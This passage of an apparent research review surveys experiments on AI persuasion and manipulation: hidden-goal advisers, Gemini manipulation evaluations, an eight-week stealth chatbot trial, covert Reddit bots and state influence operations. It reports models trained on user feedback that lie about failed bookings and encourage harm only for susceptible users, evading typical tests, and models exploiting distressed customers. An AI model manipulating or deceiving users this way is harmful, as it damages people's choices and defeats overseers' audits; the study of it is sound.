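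Whether changing an official's opinion also changes what she does depends on the decision. The planner has to rule on the data centre whatever she thinks of it, so changing her opinion may be enough to change the ruling. If she already likes the project but keeps leaving it off the agenda, more facts about drainage will not help, but getting her to name a date might.

### Warnings, suspicion and labels

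In most persuasion experiments, participants have no particular reason to distrust the chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some participants read a short warning before the conversation that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue.

In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined four opinions with a choice between two charities. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Adding which side the AI would take made no clear difference, with a reduction of 3.5 points. The warnings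 did not significantly lower people's trust in AI generally.

Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), but this estimate is rougher than the interval suggests. Warnings reduced the change by a pooled average of 2.1 points, and the pooled change without a warning was 8.4 points. That would be a cut of about a quarter, although the two averages weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may also not have been persuasion. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, and because the AI nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, this drift could look like persuasion.

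Suspicion that the AI is politically biased has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. Others read this and also saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a leading politician from that party.

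Without any message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the shorter message and by 0.86 after the one with the photograph, which is 28% less than without a message. The share who abandoned the belief completely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had seen the photograph stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

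A neutral notice that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts had no effect, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning did. The reason may be that the notice described an unintended flaw, while the warning raised the possibility that someone was using the AI to manipulate the reader. This is only a guess, because the topics and measures also differed. It would also explain why AI labels did not make messages less persuasive, since they disclose that AI wrote a message but not what its sender wants. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* tested messages about four little-known policies on 1,601 Americans. Nearly 95% of those who saw an AI label believed it, so disbelief cannot explain the result. Only older readers responded worse to an AI label than to one naming a human expert.

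A planner who knows that the developer supplied the chatbot already has the more useful information. The experiments suggest that she would be harder to persuade than the average participant, but far from immune. Her suspicion could also mislead her. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, the AI had instructions to tell the truth, and the people who resisted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs. A rival developer could discredit an honest system in the same way, by telling her whom its makers support.

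Both teams delivered their warnings just before the conversation. Officials are more likely to hear such a warning in a training course months earlier, and nobody has yet tested whether it would still work when a chatbot later gives them a report.

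## Experiments on covert manipulation of choices

In most of the experiments so far, the chatbot argued for a position and participants could see which side it was on. Other researchers have tested systems that appear to help people choose a product, an investment or a way of handling a quarrel, while steering them towards an option the researchers picked in advance. An early experiment of this kind used no language.

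### Training one model to steer another

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built a system that steered people in simple computer games. They worked in two stages:

1. They trained a small neural network, the learner model, on records of people playing a game normally. It learned to predict each player's next choice from earlier choices and rewards.
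2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the learner model. The adversary earned points whenever the learner model did what the researchers wanted, and it practised for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with human players.

The adversary then played against real people. In the first game, people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could choose when. It used the learner model, which tracked the player's choices, to predict the next one. It put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one.

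A rough calculation shows why imperfect predictions are enough. If the player has an 80% chance of choosing the target whenever the adversary places a reward, they will find about 20 of the target's 25 rewards (0.8 × 25) but only about 5 of the other square's 25 (0.2 × 25). The player will reasonably conclude that the target yields more rewards.

The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect when both squares have equal rewards. The adversary's success depended on a good model of people. In simulations with the learner model, the target was chosen 76.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for an adversary that had practised on a standard learning algorithm.

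In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw a rarer one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared and had no information about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average against the adversary, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the third game, people could invest money with the adversary, which received three times the amount and decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, returned a lot at first to win trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

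This is the clearest case in which researchers used predictions of people's choices to steer them, but the games were very narrow. Players had at most a few options and no other source of information, and in the first game the adversary controlled every reward. The researchers also had records of hundreds of people playing the same game. Nobody has such records for a head of planning, who may decide on only one data centre in her career. Dezfouli and colleagues add that an adversary may push people into situations that never arise in normal play, and that the learner model predicts choices poorly in those situations.

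### Advisers with a hidden goal

A language model can steer people's decisions without a special model of their choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people consult GPT-4o about hypothetical decisions. Some involved purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others involved emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably did not exist or a cheap product with an expensive subscription.

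Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help them. The second agent had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option and instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires and weaknesses. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three had access to the participant's personality scores.

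| Agent | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the best option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent, but 28.3% fits the effect sizes in its results. Moves to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another.

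The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these shifts, though it may have made the agent's manipulation easier to notice. Among people choosing purchases, 28.9% of those who talked to the agent with tactics spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative agent without them. Even so, more than three-quarters of participants found the manipulative agents helpful.

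The effects are large, but participants had no stake in the choice. They chose among unbranded products for an imaginary user and received about £8 whatever they picked. The study also had no human salesperson for comparison, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o was better at steering choices than a person with the same hidden goal.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a real e-book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher. Others talked to one of five leading models.

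| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% |

Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, they were no better on average than the other books. Showing the sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. The labels did not significantly reduce the effect.

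The openly persuasive chatbot exceeded the 20% expected by chance by 41 percentage points, while the one that hid its intent exceeded it by 21. Fewer people noticed any bias in the secretive chatbot (14.6%) than in the open one (22.3%). A persuader who has to stay hidden may therefore have a smaller effect, at least with these models and instructions.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The largest study of manipulation so far is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of country and domain:

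- In public policy, participants considered a proposal such as a national minimum wage in India. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.
- In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen.
- In health, they chose between a stronger food supplement with more side effects and a milder one. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

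The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictitious, which participants learned only afterwards.

A third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. With explicit steering, Gemini was also told to use particular manipulative techniques. With non-explicit steering, its instructions did not mention these techniques, and it was told not to deceive the participant or make up information.

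The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed to the side the chatbot or cards promoted. They counted it as strengthened if someone who already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, so 1 means the chatbot did no better than the cards. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

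| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or asked for adviser | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
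| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

In finance, the odds ratio of 3.44 corresponds to 65% of people who had favoured the other fund switching after talking to the chatbot, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The effects on actions were smaller. The chatbot clearly affected what people did with their money only in finance, where 62% invested their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards.

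Even that result is weak evidence that the chatbot got people to act against their interests. Participants could invest in whatever strategy they had settled on, including one the chatbot had argued against. Investing was also a reasonable bet, since a £1 bonus would double if the strategy did well and halve if it did badly, for an average of £1.25 if the two outcomes were equally likely.

In the health domain, the chatbot did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs unless it was explicitly told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to its instructions on medical subjects. Participants found it more repetitive, less engaging and less knowledgeable there than in the other domains. The researchers also suggest that the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from people who had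 tried the supplements.

The raw numbers support the second explanation. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 17% of eligible people in finance, 47% in public policy and 58% in health. With explicit steering, the chatbot did so for 49%, 56% and 59%. Finance had the highest odds ratio but the lowest share of people whose beliefs the chatbot strengthened. Much of the difference between domains therefore comes from the cards. An odds ratio below 1 in health does not mean that talking to the chatbot made people resist its advice.

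Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 tests, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. These tests show that people in different countries change their minds and spend their bonuses at different rates. Because the tests combined people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, they don't show that the chatbot is more effective in one country than another.

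### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often Gemini used eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and hostile descriptions of another group. They call this frequency the model's propensity to manipulate, and distinguish it from efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs and actions change. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one cue under explicit steering and 8.8% did under non-explicit steering.

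Explicit steering produced manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as non-explicit steering, but it was not detectably more effective in these conversations. It flipped about 49% of opposing beliefs, compared with 46% for non-explicit steering. Explicit steering did better on some measures in finance and health, where the researchers did not count cues. So how often a model uses manipulative cues is a poor guide to how effective it is, though instructing a model to manipulate sometimes makes it more effective.

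The type of cue may matter more than the number. People changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that emotional framing and appeals to authority affected behaviour most among the framings it tested, and that some of the effect remained after a week. That makes it harder to conclude that emotional pressure generally backfires.

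A language model counted the manipulative cues. It was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set that included many borderline cases, which people also disagreed about. The counts can therefore show that explicit instructions greatly increased manipulation, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model is has to measure both how often it tries to manipulate people (propensity) and how well those attempts work (efficacy). Frequent attempts that don't work may annoy or insult many people without changing what they do. A model that rarely tries to manipulate people but is good at it could pass a test that counts manipulative replies and still do serious damage when an operator gives it a goal.

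### Does a changed choice show manipulation?

Under non-explicit steering, more than nine in ten of Gemini's replies about public policy contained none of the eight cues, yet people changed their minds almost as often as when the model was instructed to manipulate them. Ordinary arguments probably caused most of these changes. This fits the earlier finding that models are most persuasive about politics when they give a lot of information, though Akbulut and colleagues did not test the effect of information separately.

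If facts work about as well as pressure, an operator has little reason to use pressure, which people may notice. A property developer's chatbot could send a planner ten accurate findings about drainage and leave out one about traffic. A filter that blocks threats, guilt trips and false deadlines would let all ten through. The omission is manipulation only if it misrepresents the case, and nobody can tell that from the ten findings alone.

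Useful information can change people's choices, so a changed choice alone does not show manipulation. An AI system can also influence choices without having a goal. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries framed products more positively.

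Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices once they knew about the hidden goal. They offered participants $1 in exchange for their book, once before and once after revealing which books were sponsored. At first, between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the reveal, the share hardly changed in the search group but fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, a net drop of roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book.

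Those people apparently would not have made the same choice had they known what the chatbot was doing. The rest may have been happy with a book they would not otherwise have noticed, or may not have cared enough to reconsider. This test also misses some manipulation, because people may go on defending a choice they were tricked into. Sabour's experiment gives stronger evidence of harm, since its options were worse by design, but even there the agent with tactics mainly made options sound pleasant and rarely fabricated information.

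### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In all these experiments with language models, the researchers gave the model its hidden goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training could produce manipulation without any such instruction. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

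The model learned to do whatever earned approval. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded. When a user wanted to take drugs and would reward encouragement, it encouraged the drug use. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations susceptible in this way. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them, while giving the other 98% suitable advice. This strategy gets the most approval because treating the susceptible users differently doesn't reduce approval from everyone else. It also makes the problem hard to find, since a test on typical users would show only good behaviour.

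Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

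Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. As evidence that something similar happens with people, they cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human approval learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that OpenAI's disclosures in 2025 drew attention to a milder risk of learning from user feedback, sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

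More recent work has tested whether models without special training exploit weaknesses when an operator gives them a goal. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, then told each model to promote the option it had not recommended. In one example, a customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

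Fourteen of the models pushed the operator's option, and twelve used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. When the operator openly stated the goal, three Gemini models pushed it in 86% to 91% of replies. The difference suggests that developers can largely prevent this behaviour.

To test whether models were targeting weakness, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who said money was tight with customers who said it was not an issue. Giving the nine open models a goal made them use the customer's situation as leverage more often, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers who said money was tight. It was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. However, the models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they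 knew a lot. The study measured only what the models wrote, not whether these appeals would have worked.

Someone who can read only the conversation has trouble proving that an operator is responsible. Trained detectors recognised exploitative replies with 79% accuracy. But when the operator told the model to hide its goal, detectors trained on openly stated goals could barely tell pushes the operator had ordered from pushes the models made on their own. They scored 53% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Training them on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%.

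## Influence in ordinary use

In the experiments on hidden goals, researchers made sure that participants discussed the choice the model was trying to influence. In ordinary use, a chatbot can influence a choice only if the subject comes up. If a developer secretly arranged for the head of planning's chatbot to favour data centres, she might spend the whole week asking it about other things, such as holiday flights. Its influence on her would depend on how often the subject came up as well as on how persuasive the chatbot was when it did.

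### An eight-week field experiment

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. Kalla also worked on the studies that compared chatbots with campaign videos. The researchers, from Columbia and Yale, built a chatbot service with web search, file uploads and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join. For the first month they paid people to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would be used to it before the persuasion began. People who already used another chatbot could import its notes on their preferences.

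The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups:

1. Stealth (1,422 people). For eight weeks, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
2. Control (1,106 people). The chatbot had no such instruction.
3. Open persuasion (632 people). These users had the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on UBI.

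Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and because it can be mentioned in answers to everyday questions about work and money. The secret instruction was to add one or two sentences about UBI when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, but at most once per conversation and only if the remark fitted naturally. Users in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

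In the final survey, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI. These were the effects, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

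For the last row, the researchers counted supporters of the payment as voting yes and everyone else as voting no.

The evidence that the stealth chatbot had any effect is thin. The result of 0.034 SD is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in just the expected direction. The researchers had preregistered that test, but they detected no effect, and no sign of one building up, in seven weekly surveys that asked one of the three questions during the experiment.

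### Why eight weeks did so little

The chatbot had few opportunities to raise UBI and did so in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mention the subject. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the chatbot mention UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

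The average of 0.034 SD therefore includes many people the chatbot never argued with. Assignment to the stealth group raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side at least once. If the instruction affected only those people, their average shift was 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD, about a fifth of the shift from the open conversation. If the chatbot's remarks had moved them as much as the open conversation did, the average for the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD, or half the open conversation's effect. The actual average was about a tenth of that conversation's effect, so the rarity of the remarks explains only part of the difference.

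The remarks were probably weak. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one. The remarks also came up while the user was trying to do something else. When the chatbot had to argue against UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. People answered the survey just after the open conversation, but they might have last seen the stealth chatbot mention UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked separately at the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the survey. Among those the chatbot reached, the estimated shift was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people chose what to talk about and when, so they may have differed from other users in ways besides timing.

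Hearing more of the chatbot's arguments did not seem to make users shift more. The researchers used each user's first month of conversations to predict how often later ones would give the chatbot an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they shifted no more. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest added effect from repetition, and even 1.87 conversations in eight weeks is very little repetition.

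The same two models could persuade people when they discussed universal basic income. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a single conversation on that subject shifted attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

A trial during the first month is more relevant to officials. The researchers paid users to discuss social media's effects on mental health with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to defend those effects with some users and to give others a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times as much as the stealth chatbot later did on UBI. The effect fell to 0.10 SD three weeks after the first measurement and to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, by the end of the main experiment. A planner who consults a chatbot about every application is in a similar position, because her job ensures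 that the subject comes up. She may also decide an application before the effect fades.

### What users noticed

Users of the stealth chatbot were more likely than the control group to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These effects of the secret instruction were small, between 0.12 and 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but larger than its 0.05-point effect on users' opinions of UBI.

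It is less certain whether the damage would drive customers away. Stealth users reported as much trust in the chatbot as other users did, and they did not send detectably fewer messages. But they were being paid to use it, which gave them a reason to continue even if they had begun to dislike it.

A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might then notice that it is trying to persuade them. People who talked to the open chatbot rated it 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated its chatbot, which discussed autumn. In the e-book experiment, too, the chatbot that hid its intent was less effective.

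### What a determined company could do

Velez and colleagues think their experiment made persuasion easier than usual, because they picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep talking, and changed the home page to steer them towards economics. They expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to persuade or give them biased sources. Users had used the chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began, whereas many people have used a commercial chatbot for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, and general warnings of that kind reduced persuasion in earlier experiments.

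A tiny effect could decide a close election if enough people used the chatbot. Among 10 million voters, a shift of one percentage point is 100,000 votes, although the confidence interval runs from a loss of 160,000 votes to a gain of 370,000. An effect that small is of little use to someone who needs one particular planner to sign something.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

If people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, its maker has few natural chances to influence their votes. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. For Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), the company analysed 250,000 American conversations from one week in late September:

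| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules | 0.002% |

In the sample, 0.01% is about 25 conversations. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), this figure is the upper end of the confidence interval, so the true share is probably lower.

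Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* analyzed separate Anthropic data from April and May and found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. This is much lower than 5.75% because it counts only conversations mainly about politics and public records, rather than every conversation that touches on policy or social issues. Most of the political conversations ended in an explanation, an analysis or a summary, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

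The share of conversations about politics rises sharply when people have to vote. In states with May primaries, political conversations increased by about 20% relative to states that voted later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help choosing when the contest was obscure, such as a judicial race or a ballot measure.

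The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one such voter, Mia Taylor of Los Angeles County, who faced dozens of local contests. She photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for, but it initially declined to answer. Someone in her position may have no existing opinion, so a biased answer could influence her more than it would a voter choosing a president. The September average therefore understates a chatbot's opportunity to influence voters in the contests they know least about.

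These figures come from a company with an interest in showing that people use its product responsibly in elections, and outsiders cannot read the conversations to check. They are also shares, so a small figure can still represent many requests. If Americans held 100 million conversations in a week, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests for voting advice. Free Systems makes a similar point about Facebook, whose executives used to stress that political content was only about 6% of what users saw.

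More importantly for decision-makers, the figures describe consumers. When Anthropic let outside researchers use the same analysis tool in the spring, it included no conversations from its business customers. An official could discuss public policy with a chatbot at work without affecting these percentages. The percentages also count what people ask about, so they cannot show whether the answers favoured one side.

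### Grok's unprompted claims

A chatbot can raise a subject unprompted. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball and sinus treatments.

This episode shows that a chatbot can push the same political claim in many conversations at once without being asked about it. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would avoid this, because users are likely to notice a remark about South Africa in an answer about sinuses. There was no control group, so the episode provides no evidence on whether the claim persuaded anyone.

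### Secret bots on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to be studied. They did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025, after checking each reply for harmful content.

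Users can award a "delta" to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. The bots also invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that their personas included a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

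The forum's moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, and Reddit threatened legal action. The university told reporters that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study but said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

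The study shows that AI-written comments can pass as human contributions for months on a well-moderated forum, and that some readers found them convincing. It is poor evidence of how persuasive the comments were. Without published results, outsiders cannot check how the team chose its threads or how well human commenters would have done on them. A delta may mean only that a reader thought an objection was good, and there is no follow-up weeks later to check whether the reader still thinks so. The invented histories also make the results harder to interpret, because a reader persuaded by a supposed trauma counsellor may be deferring to false credentials rather than to the argument.

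Even reliable results would not transfer easily to an official, because people on r/changemyview ask strangers to change their minds and reward those who succeed. The planner has not asked anyone to argue with her about the data centre, and changing her position in public could embarrass her.

### State influence campaigns

Governments have used chatbots to help spread propaganda, and much of the public evidence comes from the companies that made those chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one campaign from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

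The Russian operators targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They ran a sham research institute called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the institute published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

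The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also wrote comments for social media, which attracted few likes, views or replies. In this campaign, AI-polished articles that editors accepted reached more people than AI-written comments posted directly.

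OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on a six-level scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian campaign was the first category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. In an earlier report summarised by The Decoder, no campaign rated above category 2.

Attempts at influence still often fail. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China. The operators tried to stir up American hostility to data centres, among other things. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT*, they achieved almost nothing.

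The Russian case is good evidence that a campaign using AI can spread false claims widely, but it does little to show that AI was the reason. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them create campaign material with it. OpenAI wrote that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

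A claim's reach is also weak evidence of how many people it persuaded. An official denial shows that someone in government took a rumour seriously, perhaps because they feared that the public would believe it. OpenAI could see what the operators typed but not how readers' opinions changed. Some of the apparent successes come from the operators' own reports to their superiors, which they had a reason to exaggerate.

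### Why success would leave fewer traces

The known cases became public for reasons a careful operator could avoid. Grok's claims were blatant. The Russian operators described their work to a chatbot run by an American company, which exposed campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). If they had run an open model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no record of their work. A company that secretly slanted its own chatbot's answers would have no reason to disclose this, and the people it persuaded would think they had made up their own minds.

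A list of detected campaigns can make covert influence look less successful than it is if successful campaigns are harder to detect. Suppose 100 campaigns covertly try to influence officials and 20 succeed. If investigators discover half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will record 40 failures and 2 successes. The success rate will appear to be about 5% instead of 20%.

The bias can also run the other way. A campaign aimed at the general public becomes more visible as it succeeds, because a rumour that reaches millions also reaches fact-checkers. OpenAI's record is therefore probably a better guide to mass propaganda than to attempts to influence a few officials. None of this is evidence of many hidden successes. The field experiment avoids the problem because Velez and colleagues knew whom they had tried to persuade and measured both those who changed their minds and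 those who did not.

They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders could look for it. An auditor could send a chatbot the same questions every week and check whether its answers became more political. This should work if a company changes the instructions for everyone, but it would probably miss an instruction that applied only to the planning department's account. Williams and colleagues' model posed the same difficulty because it misbehaved only with susceptible users. To find a bias aimed at the planner, an auditor would need to see the answers she received.

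## Evidence on officials, judges, doctors and commanders

Nearly everyone in the persuasion experiments was a member of the public, and most were paid to take part. An official such as a head of planning knows her subject, has to justify her decisions and has little time for strangers' arguments. Researchers could test whether this protects her from persuasion by having a chatbot argue with serving officials and comparing their decisions with those of a control group. No such experiment on officials or legislators seems to have been published. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, point out that even the simpler question of whether politicians can rely on chatbots' advice is largely unstudied.

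Results from the public may not carry over to officials. In the petition experiments, the methods that changed opinions most were not the best at producing signatures, even though the participants were much the same. Officials are different people making different kinds of decisions. The evidence on professionals is therefore indirect and comes from tests of their biases, experiments in which they received AI advice, and attempts to predict their votes and rulings.

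### Ordinary biases in politicians and judges

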